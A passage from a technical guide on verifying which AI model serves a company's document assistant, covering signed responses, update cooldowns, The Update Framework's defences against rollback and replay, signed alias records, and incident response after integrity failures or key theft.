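timestamp:        the time of the answer
```

The provider sends the signature in the response's headers, or in a final message if the answer is streamed. The client fetches the provider's public key from a standard web address, verifies the signature, and rejects any response with a repeated nonce or a timestamp outside an accepted window. Sharif recommends a window of 300 seconds. Providers would change these keys at least monthly and remove an old key from the public list after about 30 days, so a company that may need to check an answer a year later should save the key with its logs.

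Sharif submitted the proposal as an individual Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one isn't an IETF standard. In the March 2026 version, which was set to expire on October 2, 2026, Sharif wrote that no production system signed individual answers this way.

A signature shows that the host made a claim, but the claim may be false. The host could run a much smaller model, write `reader-8b` and its weight hash into the record, and sign it, and the signature would still be valid. But if the company later recomputed the answer and found the substitution, the host couldn't deny having made the claim, which would help in a contract dispute.

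Sharif's draft format can include a hardware report that could support the claim. But the draft doesn't require the report to cover the weight hash or the signing key, and its nine steps for full verification don't include checking the report. The signature would be evidence of what ran only if the protected machine created the signing key itself and the hardware report covered both that key and the manifest digest.

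Signatures would be more useful against a reseller. If Anthropic signed Claude's answers, a reseller couldn't produce a valid signature for an answer from another company's model, and an answer from a cheaper Claude model would carry that model's name. The company would still have to trust Anthropic, as it does when it buys directly. The company's gateway should check the signatures, because LiteLLM may rewrite a request before it reaches the provider, and the assistant's copy would then have a different hash from the version the provider received.

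### Options for the document assistant

| Option | What the company must trust | Cost | For a host of `reader-8b` | For Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The chip makers, the accepted software and the site's physical security | About 1–3% of throughput when busy and well configured | Possible now on confidential cloud GPUs | Anthropic has published only a sketch, for its own use |
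| Sampled recomputation | The company's own copy of the model | About 1% more computing to check 1% of answers | Possible now if the host agrees on seeds and settings | Needs an auditor with the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics, the checking program and the origin of the commitment | 41–95 times the ordinary calculation | Research software only | Prototype tested on a Llama model |
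| Signed responses | The signer's honesty | Very little | Only if the host builds it | Not a standard feature |

Cai and colleagues named adoption by providers as the main barrier to using trusted hardware, and it is still the obstacle for Claude. In its article, noze describes itself as being in the same position as most Claude customers, since the proof available in production today is a log. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic at least avoid relying on a reseller.

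The company has more bargaining power with hosts of `reader-8b`, because many hosts can serve the same public files. It can ask for a contract that provides an attested endpoint and the source code for the measured image. The endpoint's report would include the client's nonce, the connection key and the lab's manifest digest. If no host agrees, the company can rent a confidential GPU machine and start its own image. It would have to run the server itself, but it could write the accepted list from software it had built.

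## Update models and respond when a check fails

The checks so far compare a model with a value that the company recorded earlier. When the lab repairs a fault in `reader-8b`, someone has to change that value. A server that follows `main` would pick up the repair at its next download, but it would also pick up an intruder's files. A pinned server downloads neither until someone edits the pin. The company therefore needs a rule for updating its pins and a plan for when a check fails.

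### Automatic updates, reviewed updates and waiting periods

With automatic updates, a program installs each new version as soon as it appears, while reviewed updates need a person's approval first. The company can add a waiting period, often called a cooldown, to either method, so its tools ignore any version less than, say, seven days old.

Waiting works because people usually discover malicious releases quickly. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten attacks, eight of which gave the attackers less than a week. The table adds cases from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* and from Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, to some already covered:

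| Malicious content | Time available | Would a three-day wait have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | 4–5 hours | Yes |
| chalk and debug packages, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| Telnyx package, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Microsoft's durabletask package, May 2026 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Under 3 hours | Yes |
| `trivy-action` tags, March 2026 | About 12 hours | No |

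A signature check would have accepted LiteLLM 1.107.0, but waiting even one day before updating would have kept it out. The Trivy attackers moved existing tags, so there was no new version to wait for, and only a pin helps against that kind of attack. Schneider reports that attackers did the same to 23 tags of `codfish/semantic-release-action` on June 24, 2026.

A waiting period also depends on a reliable start date. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the tagged commit, so a 100-day-old commit released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Attackers can also write false dates into commits, as they did at Checkmarx. Counting from the day the company's own systems first recorded the digest is safer. According to Willison, PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, which closes a related gap.

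*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on someone else to discover the attack. The March attack on LiteLLM gives this some support, because PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. But discovery doesn't always require a victim, because security researchers regularly scan PyPI's packages. Reports from trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of the Telnyx package.

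The objection is stronger for model weights. Scanners can recognize password-stealing code within hours, but few people examine new weights, and a backdoor may stay hidden for months. GitHub itself says that waiting does little against dormant backdoors. For `reader-8b`, the company's own tests matter more than how long it waits.

### When waiting leaves a flaw open

In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed a flaw that let attackers read and possibly change the gateway's database without a valid key. LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. *CVE-2026-42208* (Paganini, 2026) dates the fixed release to April 19. A warning reached GitHub's global database on April 24 at 16:17 UTC, and Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed the first attack 36 hours and 7 minutes later. The attacker targeted the three database tables with the most valuable secrets.

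| Update rule | Earliest date for the repair |
|---|---|
| Automatic | April 19 |
| Three-day wait | April 22 |
| Seven-day wait, but none for security fixes | April 24 |
| Seven-day wait for everything | April 26, the day of the first attack |

Many tools therefore exempt security fixes. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 14, 2026, but opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The exemption starts only when a tool receives notice that a release is a security fix, which took five days here. The exemption also doesn't help with actions that the company pins by hash, because they get no security alerts. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the installed version has a known flaw.

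Neglect usually delays updates far longer than a planned wait does. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security releases. The median was 110.6 days without Dependabot, 73.2 days with its security updates and 10.4 days for projects that had configured regular version updates. Projects that configure updates are probably more careful in other ways too, so Dependabot may not account for the whole difference.

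*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects before the three-day default existed and found 135 that had adopted a wait. Seven days was the most common choice, used in 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay. One project had no delay because it had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`.

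For the document assistant, a seven-day wait followed by review suits packages, actions and container images. Someone should also read security notices every day and be able to approve a fix at once. The company should update `reader-8b`, the contracts adapter and the Claude snapshot only after running its own tests.

### Old versions with valid signatures

A model's signature stays valid after the lab finds a fault in the model. In a rollback attack, someone who controls the download site supplies an old version with a known flaw, and the signature check still succeeds. In a freeze attack, they keep supplying the version users already have and withhold the repaired one. The KServe proposal in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* leaves open how to require a recent version.

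The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, addresses both attacks with small signed files called metadata, each with a version number and an expiry date. The client, the program that fetches updates, rejects metadata with a lower version number than the last it accepted, which stops a rollback. It also rejects expired metadata, so a freeze can't go unnoticed indefinitely. An attacker who controls the connection can still block the update, but the client can report a problem.

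TUF divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The accepted keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of all targets metadata | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version and digest of the latest snapshot metadata | Online, because a program signs often |

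The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, but a thief can't use it to approve a new file. Each role can also have a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year. With a threshold of two out of three keys, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

This assumes the thefts are independent. In October, a single compromised account led LiteLLM's attacker to both tokens needed for a release. The three keys should therefore be on separate devices that no single administrator can reach.

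### The client's checks in order

A TUF client starts with a trusted copy of the root metadata, which came with the software. It then works through the following steps:

1. **Time.** It records the current time and uses it for every expiry check.
2. **Root.** It downloads newer root metadata one version at a time. Each version number must be exactly one higher than the last, and enough of both the old and the new root keys must have signed. The client then checks that the newest version hasn't expired.
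3. **Timestamp.** It checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. If the number is the same as before, nothing has changed and the client stops.
4. **Snapshot.** It compares the digest with the one in the timestamp metadata, then checks the signatures and version. It also checks that no targets metadata has disappeared or gone back to a lower version, and that the snapshot hasn't expired.
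5. **Targets.** It checks the digest against the snapshot metadata if a digest is listed there, then the signatures, version and expiry date.
6. **File.** It downloads the file, stops at the listed size, and compares the digest.

If a check fails, the client discards the new metadata, reports the failure and can try again later. It doesn't download a large model until the metadata has passed the checks.

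An intruder who has stolen keys could also sign metadata with a very high version number, which would make every later legitimate version look like a rollback. In TUF, this is called a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root role replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys. Clients then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot metadata and accept lower version numbers again.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a narrow threat. It also creates a new way to fail, since clients will refuse a good model if the signing program stops and the metadata expires. A company that relies on automatic repairs probably needs regular re-signing, but one that reviews every release can use longer expiry periods and have someone check the lab's announcements.

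### A signed record for a convenient name

The company can keep a convenient name without running all of TUF. Its start command can refer to `reader-8b-production`, provided that this name leads to a signed record:

```
name:             reader-8b-production
manifest digest:  sha256:DIGEST-MANIFEST-1.2
record version:   41
expires:          2026-12-08 12:00 UTC
```

Two of three authorized operators must sign each record. Before a server loads the model, a startup program verifies the signatures, the name, the record version and the expiry date, then compares the files with the manifest. It has to check the name because the same operators also sign records for `reader-8b-test`. Without that check, someone could put an untested model into production by copying a test record.

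The record version counts changes to the name and is separate from the model's own version. The startup program needs the highest record version that any server has accepted, but a new pod doesn't have it, so the operators should keep it in protected storage outside the pod. If two records have the same record version, their contents must match.

Here is how the name might change over a few days:

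| Event | Record offered | Model | Highest number accepted before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 41 | 1.2 | 41 | Accepted |
| Promotion, December 2 | 42 | 1.3 | 41 | Accepted |
| Rollback, December 4 | 43 | 1.2 | 42 | Accepted |
| Replay, December 5 | 42 | 1.3 | 43 | Refused |

After the lab releases version 1.3, the operators verify its signature, point `reader-8b-test` at the new manifest and run their contract questions on it. When the results are good enough, two operators promote the version by signing record 42 for production with the same digest, and the cluster replaces its servers one at a time.

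**Rollback.** Two days later, the lawyers notice that version 1.3 overlooks termination clauses. Before rolling back, the operators check that version 1.3 didn't fix a security flaw, since the rollback would reopen it. They can't reuse record 41, because the servers would refuse its lower number, so they sign record 43, which points to the old manifest again.

In a replay attack, an intruder who can write to the record store puts record 42 back. Its signatures are valid, it hasn't expired, and version 1.3 matches its manifest. The startup program refuses the record only because 42 is lower than 43.

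The intruder could instead hide record 44 when the operators publish it. Servers would then keep accepting record 43 until it expired, up to a week later. The operators could shorten this period by having an automated job confirm the current record number every day with a separate key that can't approve a model.

For `general-model`, the record would contain the Claude snapshot's name instead of a manifest digest. The platform team could compare that name with the gateway's configuration file and database. The comparison would reveal an unauthorized change at the gateway, but not one inside Anthropic.

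### What to do when a check fails

Suppose a scheduled check finds that the chat template on one of the three `reader-8b` servers no longer matches the manifest. The operators should take these steps in order:

1. **Isolate the server.** They stop sending it questions and cut its network access. They don't delete the pod yet, because Kubernetes deletes the shared model folder along with it.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** They copy the files, the signature, the alias record, the pod's description and the logs to storage that the server can't change. They also record the digest of each copy.
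3. **Repeat the check.** On a clean machine, they download the pinned commit again and hash the files.
4. **Find the cause.** Until they know it, they treat the case as a possible attack.
5. **Find the affected answers.** Staff may already be relying on them.

If the new download matches the manifest, the fault is in the local copy. A disk error might truncate a file or change a few bytes at random, but it won't add a readable sentence to a chat template, so a change like that suggests someone edited the file. If the new download doesn't match either, the operators should first check whether someone recorded the wrong digest, because moving a branch can't change which files a full commit hash selects.

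The first signs often point to one cause:

| Cause | First signs for a downloaded model | First signs for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | One server differs, a file is too short, or a new download matches | Errors or cut-off answers for a short time |
| Announced update | The files match a newer signed manifest, and the lab has published release notes | The `model` field changes on an announced date |
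| Unannounced change | Every new download differs in the same way and has the right signature, but there is no notice | Answers, speed or cost change while the name stays the same |
| Attack | The signature is missing or has the wrong signer, a small file contains new instructions, or the publisher denies the release | The gateway has an unknown route, or someone uses a provider key from an unfamiliar place |

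These signs can mislead. An attacker with access to the lab's release system can produce a correctly signed "unannounced change", so the operators should ask the lab about it using contact details they already had. The lab may then publish a list of safe versions. After the March attack, LiteLLM published SHA-256 digests for the package and container releases it had audited. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that their team had checked the last 20 versions by hand and that an outside firm had reviewed them. Even so, a digest the company recorded before the attack is better evidence, because the intruder could not have influenced it.

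If an attack is possible, the company must also replace passwords and keys. The Eclipse Foundation advises projects to list every credential that an affected build job could reach, replace all of them, and inspect whatever the job published. For the model server, the list includes its storage and hub credentials, and the company should assume someone may have copied the contracts the server read. Schneider describes how Grafana Labs replaced many tokens on the day of an attack in May 2026 but missed one. The attackers kept using it and sent a ransom demand five days later. The company should therefore try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.

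### Find the affected answers

The period to review runs from the last successful check until the operators isolated the server. If the server passed on Monday at 08:00 and failed on Thursday at 14:00, every answer it gave in those 78 hours is suspect unless reliable evidence shows when the file changed.

Suppose the three servers answered 900 contract questions in that time. If the assistant's log records which server answered each question, staff have to review about 300 answers instead of all 900. The log should also record the time of the last check and the manifest digest from it. The operators should rely on the assistant's log rather than the server's, which an intruder might have edited.

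When a check fails, staff can rerun the same questions on a verified server and first review the original answers that differ in substance from the new ones. They also need to trace where people used the original answers, such as in a summary sent to a client. For a hosted model, the company can select answers to review by provider, snapshot and time, but it may never learn exactly when an unannounced change began.

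### A stolen signing key

If someone steals the lab's signing key, the company should immediately remove the key from its acceptance rule. Model versions that the company approved before the theft can keep running, because their digests are in its own records. For any other model, the company needs independent evidence that the signature is older than the theft, such as an entry in a transparency log, because a thief with a bare key can write any date into a file.

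After a signing key is stolen, the lab has to distribute a new one. Users can't trust an announcement signed only with the stolen key, since the thief could have written it. TUF avoids this problem by keeping the root keys separate. To replace a stolen targets key, the root key holders sign new metadata that lists the replacement. If the thief has some root keys but fewer than the threshold, the holders of the remaining keys can approve new ones. For example, if the old root metadata requires two signatures and the new metadata requires three, the new version needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones.

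If the thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold, clients can't tell the thief's metadata from the lab's. The lab must then deliver new keys some other way. According to The Update Framework, it is safest to assume that attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines.

An attacker may also get a malicious release signed without stealing the key. In March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to sign LiteLLM's releases so that users could detect tampering, but in October the attacker got the release system to sign the malicious version. Replacing the key isn't enough to stop this, because the attacker can get the system to sign with the new key too. The company should refuse new releases until the publisher has explained how the attacker got in and what has changed.

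### A signer identity that changes hands

An identity can also pass to someone else without being stolen. The lab might sell its GitHub organization, or let the domain behind its signing address expire. The new owner could then produce signatures that match the company's rule.

Sigstore's certificates for GitHub jobs contain the same kind of ID numbers as GitHub's lockfile. The company should record these numbers so it can detect when a stranger registers an abandoned name. They won't help it detect a sale in which the new owner takes over the existing account.

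In an orderly handover, the old signer names the new one in a signed statement, and the new signer signs it too. The company should confirm the change through a separate channel and decide whether it trusts the new owner. If the old signer can't be reached, the company should treat the new one as a new supplier and review its first release from the beginning.

### Watch the transparency log

Someone has to compare the log with a list of expected signatures. The lab can run a program that checks each new entry under its identity for a matching release. If there is no match, the lab has a reason to stop releases and investigate. The program should run at least every few minutes, because several of the attacks above lasted only about two hours, and a daily report would have arrived too late.

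The company can watch the lab's identity as well, and it should watch its own if it uses keyless signing for alias records. A false release from the lab's normal build job may look right in the log, so the lab should also confirm that a person it trusts requested each release.

### When a provider retires a pinned model

When a model version is retired, the platform team must update by a fixed date and cannot roll back afterwards. The team should put each shutdown date in its calendar and move to the replacement at least a month earlier, so that it can still roll back if staff find problems.

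Switching to a replacement model may require changing more than the model name. OpenAI will shut down `gpt-5-pro-2025-10-06` on December 11, 2026, and recommends `gpt-5.6-sol` as its replacement, but customers also have to set `reasoning.mode` to `pro`. A fine-tuned model can also stop working when OpenAI retires its base model.

The platform team should keep its test questions, scoring rules and a sample of the old model's answers in its own storage, because a vendor's testing platform may shut down before the model does. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could run such tests, to shut down on November 30, 11 days before several GPT-5 and o3 snapshots. Once the old model has shut down, the team can compare the new model only with the saved answers.
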